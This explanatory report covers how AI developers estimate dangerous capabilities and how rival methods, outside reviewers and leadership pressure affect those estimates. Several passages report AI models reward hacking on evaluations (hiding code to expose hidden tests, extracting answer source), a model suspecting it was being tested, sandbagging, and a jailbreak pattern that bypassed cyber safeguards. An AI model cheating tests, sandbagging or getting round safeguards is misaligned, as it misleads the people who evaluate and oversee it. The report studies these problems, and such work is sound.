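# Independent review of AI developers' capability estimates by rival methods

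## How developers estimate what their own models can do

A capability estimate is a judgement of what an AI model can do, or how much it speeds up some kind of work, together with the evidence for that judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most advanced models make these estimates about their own models. The most important estimates concern dangerous abilities: helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research well enough to help build the next model faster.

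The companies have tied obligations to these estimates. Each publishes a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or further steps. A determination is a developer's formal decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. Deciding that it has can lead to delay, tighter security and public disclosure. If not, work continues as before. The people who decide also run the business that would bear these burdens. Their estimates may still be right, and they have access to evidence that few outsiders see. But this conflict of interest raises three questions. Do teams outside the control of a developer's leadership, using different methods, estimate better? How does pressure from leadership influence an estimate? And which institutional rules stop leadership from overriding a dissenting estimate, meaning one that contradicts the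 estimate it has adopted or prefers?

### What hangs on the result

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July 2026, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research and development. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to observe or expect improvement in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, so that the trend points to still faster progress.

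Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two baseline years of progress into one. Suppose that in a baseline year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would then give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. Researchers who get twice as much done will not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this line, its commitments require it to send its risk report (a periodic written case about its models' risks) to at least one outside reviewer if the public version has significant redactions. They also require it to delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This requirement lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a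 significant lead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened real-world systems without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

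Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A developer that measured a tripling of the pace might therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

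These policies began as voluntary promises, and law has started to overlap with them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Developers also still revise the thresholds against which they judge their own estimates. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Anthropic revised its research threshold in both April and July of that year.

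### From test to determination

Developers first choose which threats to assess. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can describe a plausible way the ability could lead to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and can find or build a test for it. It stopped tracking persuasion this way in 2025 because persuasion did not meet these criteria. Anthropic's research threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including weapons and energy, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

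Staff then build or choose tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached the capability level in question. It keeps slower and more expensive "deep dives", such as expert probing by hand, laboratory studies and outside evaluations, for cases that need more evidence. Much of this testing is indirect. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover sensitive knowledge across five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Someone still has to argue that good answers to such questions mean the model would really help an attacker.

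A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, computing budget, further training) that testers put into bringing out its best performance. Much of this effort goes into the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. When the institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget tested.

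A single round of testing therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability, and OpenAI's framework treats it as one. Developers sometimes fail to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in a review of its first year under its own policy, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

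Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures how well models work on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

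A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI considers this mildly reassuring but also a reason for caution. That seems fair, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

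Developers then have to judge whether the results meet the threshold. At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. It doesn't decide on scores alone, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

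Anthropic's equivalent document is the risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers the threats the company considered, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. In-house experts write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review at each step from research to internal use to release.

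OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had run further evaluations and believed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The August statement is more instructive because OpenAI had to decide how to treat the model while the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out that it met the threshold.

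### When tests saturate

A test is saturated when models score near its maximum, so that it no longer separates them. This is a problem for capability estimates because developers have used tests mainly to rule out dangerous abilities. If a model fails easy questions about laboratory work after a serious attempt at elicitation, it probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model that answers every question correctly may still be unable to do so, but the test then gives developers little basis for ruling the ability out.

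In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's AI research threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

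Developers can build harder tests, which would help, but part of the problem is what the thresholds now require them to measure. Anthropic's acceleration threshold compares the pace of progress at a whole company or in a whole field with the pace without AI tools, which nobody observed because the tools were already in use. Testing a single model cannot measure that difference. Staff have to judge how much faster the work goes, how much of the gain comes from AI rather than extra colleagues or computing power, and whether the trend will continue. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, it had to clarify that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays level because other factors are slowing it down.

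Anthropic had already moved away from fixed tests in 2024, when it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change was a reasonable response to tests that age quickly, and staff who use a model every day also notice things that a benchmark misses. But an employee's impression is harder for an outsider to check than a test result, because the outsider can rerun the test.

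### Three kinds of outside check

Developers bring in outsiders for quite different jobs, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body describing its own members' practices, so its categories show how developers see the role of outside assessment.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, whether by rerunning its tests, examining whether they measure what they should, or tracing the argument from results to conclusion. In a confirmatory review, the reviewer takes no new measurements and judges only whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to find out how dangerous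 a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed them its methods and results over several weeks and asked for criticism. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Such reviews are limited because the reviewer sees only what the developer recorded. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that show up only when somebody runs the test.

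In a robustness assessment, the assessor studies the same question with a different method of their own choosing. Examples include METR's time horizons and Apollo's work on deception. The Forum also includes attempts to break safeguards. In one of these, the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 past its protections on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Two methods with different weaknesses are both more credible if they agree, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the developer has learned something that a review of its own paperwork was unlikely to find.

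In supplementation, outside experts provide knowledge that the developer's staff lack. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to test their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and to score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI used these scores in its assessment. Supplementation can greatly improve a developer's estimate, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a separate estimate to compare with it.

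The kind of review a model gets depends partly on the estimate being reviewed. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, with independent methods added as they get closer. Anthropic requires outside review only if it has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold and has heavily redacted the report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. Anthropic says it is working towards making outside review a regular practice. Under the rules as written, though, a developer that underestimates its model can also avoid the review that might have exposed the mistake.

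### Independence of people, data and method

"Independent" can describe the people who make an estimate, the data they use or the method they apply, and an assessment can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

Independence of people concerns who employs the assessors and what they stand to lose. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, as well as teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like it. Independence of data concerns where the evidence comes from. The gpt-oss reviewers worked for other organisations but read results that OpenAI had produced, so any flaw in the experiment would also have affected their review. Independence of method concerns whether the developer's and the reviewers' estimates would go wrong in the same way. An outside team that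 reruns the developer's test produces fresh data, but if the test measures the wrong thing, both teams' estimates will be wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own employees can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are separate enough from the team that made the original estimate. These employees may use a new method and new data but still answer to the same chief executive.

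OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness, and advises them on getting the most out of its models. This should reduce underestimates, which are a problem for outsiders who have only days or weeks with a model. It may also make their estimates less independent by bringing their method closer to OpenAI's, although they remain free to test in other ways.

Between 2023 and September 2026, METR carried out most of its published evaluations in partnership with developers, as the list in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows. It takes no payment for this work but has relied on companies for access and free use of their models. It evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. Those evaluations were the most independent, but METR does such work after release, too late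 to affect the decision to release. An evaluator with no access to a company also can't see how much the company's staff have come to rely on a model.

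## Different ways to measure one capability, and what a second method adds

AI research acceleration is how much AI systems speed up AI development, given as a multiple of an earlier pace. At 1.5, a company makes eighteen months of progress in a year. Nobody can observe how fast the work would go without AI, so researchers have to estimate the acceleration indirectly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI takes over inside a company. They propose a wider set of metrics that includes staff surveys and controlled trials.

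The four most important methods here are asking staff how much AI helps them, running an experiment that randomly assigns who may use it, measuring how long a task a model can complete, and tracking a combined score across many benchmarks. Each method tends to err in a different way.

### Staff surveys

In a survey, the researcher asks workers to imagine last month without AI and estimate how much less work they would have done. The median or mean answer is the self-reported uplift, the workers' own estimate of how much more productive AI makes them. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one over its internal chat.

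Survey estimates of how much AI helps technical workers depend heavily on what the survey asks. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. When asked about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, the median respondent reported a gain of 3x. METR also asked in three ways about value, meaning how much more useful work they delivered, and the medians fell between 1.4x and 2x. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this large speedup adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. Value is the better guide to acceleration, but it is harder to estimate. METR designed two of its value questions to give matching answers, and the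 answers differed.

Survey estimates tend to be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew of earlier research in which people overrated AI's help, so they may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. Selection is another problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

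Developers' own surveys have been smaller. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview. A bigger sample would make the average less noisy, but it wouldn't correct the bias if most people overrate AI's help. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff they oversee, since they may give less biased answers.

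### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, nobody has to imagine working without AI. Researchers collect a list of real tasks, let chance decide which ones people may use AI for, and record how long each takes. The effect is

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so S = −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI. Because chance assigns the tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult on average.

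*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers chose and completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They defined each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, so AI could not change what counted as a task. They also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers used these forecasts to correct for differences in task difficulty. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

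The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a time saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

These programmers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad at estimating in general. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and a survey of them would have shown a speed-up when AI had slowed them down. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, which makes this the most direct evidence that self-reported uplift can mislead.

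Screen recordings showed that, with AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Several of these would matter much less on a new project, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising.

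The slowdown result is now out of date, since much stronger tools have replaced the ones in the trial. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x. Both intervals include no effect, so the raw data alone don't establish that AI helped.

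METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed these programmers up, and by more than the data suggest, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection problem worse. And some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so the time they spent on each task became hard to measure.

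METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The 2025 slowdown therefore can't be used as an estimate for current tools, and the follow-up is only weak evidence of the size of the gain. The gap between what developers felt and what researchers measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. It may have narrowed as developers gained experience, but the follow-up can't show whether it did.

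The fixes METR is considering involve trade-offs. For example, assigning whole people to work with or without AI would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but it would make recruiting heavy AI users even harder. A different approach is to study records of work already done. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 coding sessions from seven METR staff. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave savings of between about 1.5x and 13x. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the real gain is substantially lower. The follow-up trial probably errs low and this method probably errs high, so using both gives a better idea of the real gain than using either alone,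 though they studied different people.

### Task time horizons

A time horizon measures what a model can do by itself, using a set of tasks and the time a skilled human needs for each. METR's set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR runs the model on them, fits a curve to its success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

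METR can find the point where a model's success rate drops to half only if it has tasks that the model fails. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. By early 2026, METR considered even its expanded task set nearly saturated.

Other errors can make the estimate too high. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, almost two thirds of the tasks in HCAST, one of the task collections METR uses, carry some risk that models saw relevant material in training, and around a third have solutions that can be found in the training data. The critique also criticises how researchers collected the human times. If the people who set those times were unusually slow, every horizon would be too long. Automatic grading can also be too generous. In research summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software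 projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model reward hacking, or cheating, more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

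| How METR scored attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model, the tasks and the team were the same each time, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. None of the rules is neutral. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Scoring it as success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model's limit. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

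METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied partly on the developer's data. METR was right to publish all three numbers, because a reader who saw only the standard 11.3 hours would not have known how much the estimate depended on one scoring rule.

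Even a precise time horizon would not tell us how much a model accelerates a company's research, because doubling the horizon doesn't double the speed of research. Estimating the acceleration also requires an argument about how much of the research consists of tasks like those in the test, and what else slows it down.

### The trend of a combined index

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. It can put an easier and a harder benchmark on one scale because some models have been tested on both.

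The statistics come from item response theory, a way of scoring exams in which people answer different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the calculation for a mathematics index on a comparable scale. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model one unit below has 27%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Plotting the scores against release dates gives the pace of progress, and a steeper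 line means faster progress.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress had sped up on every measure except the WeirdML index. On the other three, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

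This could overstate how general the acceleration is. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits that explanation, although Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

A larger problem for this question is that an index tracks progress whatever its cause. Reasoning models arrived with new training methods and more computing power spent on each answer. These changes would have made the index rise faster even if AI had given researchers no help.

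Two indices can also be less independent than they look. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared two readings of Claude Mythos Preview. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put the model on trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd suspected that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agent tasks. A commenter replied that both readings came from the same Anthropic data, and that one had been converted to Epoch AI's scale. If the commenter is right, the two readings are a single measurement, and the disagreement is about how to convert the scores.

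### Converting one result into another

Before two results can be compared, they have to describe the same thing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how different the numbers can look for one company at one time. He stresses that this is his own view and that some of his colleagues disagree. He starts from Anthropic's statement that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model, research output is

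Y = C^β × O^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work (such as thinking and communicating), and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays constant and code grows eightfold, output grows by 8^β. With β at one half, each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much.

Research also needs computing power, which doesn't grow just because people write code faster. Kwa uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that overall progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. This gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Eight times the code, 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the overall pace are therefore consistent, so a team that reports the first number may not disagree with one that reports the last.

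The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the data. Kwa's 2.8 stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code and other work can replace each other. But he fixes β at one half for simplicity, and the result is sensitive to that choice. The same formulas give an overall pace of about 1.4 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 2.2 if they spent 70%, so uncertainty about this one input can put the estimate on either side of a doubling. The estimate also falls if AI writes longer code for the same function. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and output per researcher falls to around 2 in a version of his model that separates routine from important code.

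### What a second estimate adds

Suppose that two teams estimate the same quantity, and that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average over many repetitions. Each has variance s², the usual measure of how widely an estimate scatters. Their errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is

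Var((X + Y)/2) = (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2.

If the teams use similar methods and r = 0.8, the variance is 0.9s², and the typical error (the square root of the variance) shrinks by only about 5%. If they use different methods and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.6s² and the typical error shrinks by about 23%.

Adding more teams with similar methods doesn't help much. For n teams, the variance of the average estimate is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Ten teams at r = 0.8 reduce it to 0.82s², and adding more can't bring it below 0.8s². Two teams at r = 0.2 reduce it to 0.6s². If an outside group can run only one assessment, it will usually learn more from a rival method based on different data or assumptions than from repeating the developer's test.

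If both estimates have the same bias b, their mean also has bias b, whatever r is. For example, if the true acceleration is 1.5 and both teams rely on surveys that overstate it by 0.5, each estimate is 2.0 on average, and so is their mean. Comparing the estimates doesn't reveal the shared bias, because it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Different biases can at least show up as a disagreement, and they partly cancel in the mean if they point in opposite directions.

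How surprising a disagreement is also depends on r, because the variance of the difference between two unbiased estimates is 2s²(1 − r). If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of at least 2s would occur by chance about one time in nine when r = 0.2, but only about once in 600 times when r = 0.8. So when two teams using nearly the same method get very different results, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or scored something differently, as happened with the scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a survey and a trial differ by the same amount, chance may be enough to explain it.

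The formula assumes that both estimates are equally precise. If one is much worse, a simple average can be less accurate than the better estimate alone. For example, if one team's typical error is three times the other's and the errors are unrelated, the average has two and a half times the variance of the better estimate. It would be better to give the worse estimate less weight. It is also hard to know r for estimates of AI research acceleration. To measure it, researchers would need many cases in which they had applied both methods and later learned the truth. For now, they have to judge it by checking whether the methods share staff, tasks, or a model of how code becomes progress.

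### Whether a model can do something, and how much it helps

Averaging results makes sense for a quantity such as acceleration, but much less sense when the question is whether a model can do something at all. If the developer's staff fail to get a model to break into a test network and an outside team succeeds, the outside team's success shows that the model can do it.

A valid success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers' elicitation was weak. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that researchers don't yet understand how better prompts, tools and other improvements made after a model's main training will affect its performance. When teams disagree about whether a model can do something dangerous, reviewers should therefore accept the highest valid result, even if several other teams failed.

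The result does have to be valid. Stealing the answer to a cryptography problem isn't evidence of skill in cryptography, though it may be worrying in its own right. Reviewers should also rule out that the model had memorised the solution, that a person supplied the difficult step, or that the grading was wrong. One success in a hundred attempts shows only that success is possible. If a threshold requires a model to do something reliably, reviewers need its success rate, and choosing the luckiest run would overstate it.

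Suppose two unbiased estimates of a capability have normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of r. A worried reviewer who always chooses the higher estimate will overstate the true value by s × √((1 − r)/π) on average, which is about half of s when r = 0.2. A developer who always chooses the lower one will understate it by the same amount. It may still make sense to act on the higher estimate if underestimating the capability would be more dangerous, but that is a decision about how much risk to accept and should be kept separate from the estimate.

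In the 2025 trial, tools built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet made experienced programmers slower. Yet Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an AI agent using the same model, working alone, could often write the core of the code the projects needed, though it usually left out documentation and tests or broke the projects' style rules. A test of ability would have missed the slowdown, and the trial alone would have given a poor idea of what the model could do.

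### Judging an estimate when nobody knows the true value

The two teams can rarely check their estimates against the true acceleration, but there are three ways to find out which estimates deserve more trust.

One method is to wait for outcomes that the estimates imply. If a team says that the pace of progress has doubled and will stay there, the scores of later models should rise at that pace, after allowing for growth in computing power. Epoch AI chose among its curves this way. It fitted each one to the early data only, predicted the scores of models released over the following six months, measured the error, then added another data point and repeated the process. A curve that fits past data closely can still do poorly on this test.

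Outcomes are less helpful for judging estimates of dangerous abilities. If a developer decides that a model could help with a cyberattack and adds strong safeguards, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the decision was wrong. But if a later team succeeds with the same model and better tools, an earlier conclusion that the model couldn't do the task was wrong.

Teams can also estimate the same thing again with fuller data and see which of the original figures was closer. METR did this for GPT-5.4, and its second, lower time horizon deserves more trust because reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. But a later estimate can also be less reliable. METR's follow-up trial had more programmers and over three times as many tasks as the original, but METR trusts it less as a measure of AI's effect because so many of the people and tasks that mattered most were missing.

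The third way is to ask for forecasts and score them. Suppose one team gives a 20% chance that a model will pass some test by June, and another gives 60%. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The teams score 0.64 and 0.16 if the model passes, and 0.04 and 0.36 if it fails. One event proves little, since a careful team can be unlucky, but over dozens of forecasts the better team should have the lower average score.

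The scoring rule should reward people for giving their honest estimate. Becker and colleagues offered most of their expert forecasters $50 multiplied by one minus the square of their error, with a minimum of zero. They acknowledged that, because of this minimum, an expert could sometimes expect to earn more by giving a number other than their true belief. The rule also penalized errors lightly. A forecaster who was off by 0.5, the difference between no effect and tasks taking half as long, would still have earned $37.50.

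Scored forecasts can link tests to consequences too. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, how likely a threefold acceleration was if models reached certain test results. Forecasters have to say what a result would mean before they know it. METR would also like to survey the same workers again. The median respondent in 2026 expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could compare that with what respondents report then. This would test whether people's answers are consistent, but both numbers would still be self-reports.

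*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that new data may not settle disputes in which experts start from different assumptions. Someone who thinks computing power limits progress can accept every survey and trial described here and still expect little acceleration, while someone who thinks researchers' labour is the limit will expect a lot. More measurements of coding speed won't change either person's mind. They would have to agree beforehand on a test for which they predict different results, such as measuring how much progress speeds up when researchers get much better AI tools but no extra computing power.

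## How pressure from leadership changes an estimate

Leadership can change a capability estimate without anyone falsifying a result. Before the estimate reaches the people who make a determination, staff decide what counts as the capability, how long to test, what to ask and which results to pass on. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, and a manager can favour the ones that lead to a preferred outcome. Often the manager doesn't need to give an instruction, because staff know what harm a high or low result would do.

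| Decision | Can make the capability look lower | Can make it look higher |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threshold | Require the model to do the whole job alone | Count help with part of the job |
| Setting test time and elicitation budget | Stop early and use basic tools | Keep retrying and count shortcuts as successes |
| Wording questions | Ask whether AI could replace a researcher | Ask how much faster AI makes single tasks |
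| Choosing among estimates | Report the lowest | Report the highest |
| Asking people to reconsider | Question only those who gave high answers | Question only those who gave low answers |
| Summarising for the public | Leave out the strongest signs of the capability | Leave out the failures |

The evidence that AI developers have done any of this varies in quality. A company's own documents are the strongest evidence because anyone can compare one version with the next, but they seldom give the reason for a change. Named witnesses stake their reputations on what they say, though they often speak for an employer. Anonymous sources may talk more freely, but readers can't judge how much they saw or what they want.

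### Changing the threshold

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 included in the original promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

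Anyone can check this change in the policies, but they don't show that Anthropic dropped the tests in order to release Opus 4, and a company that finds its old tests poor has good reason to replace them. Still, Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards under criteria it had rewritten while its models were improving. Outsiders can't easily tell whether new criteria are better or just more convenient unless the company explains the change before it knows what result each version would give.

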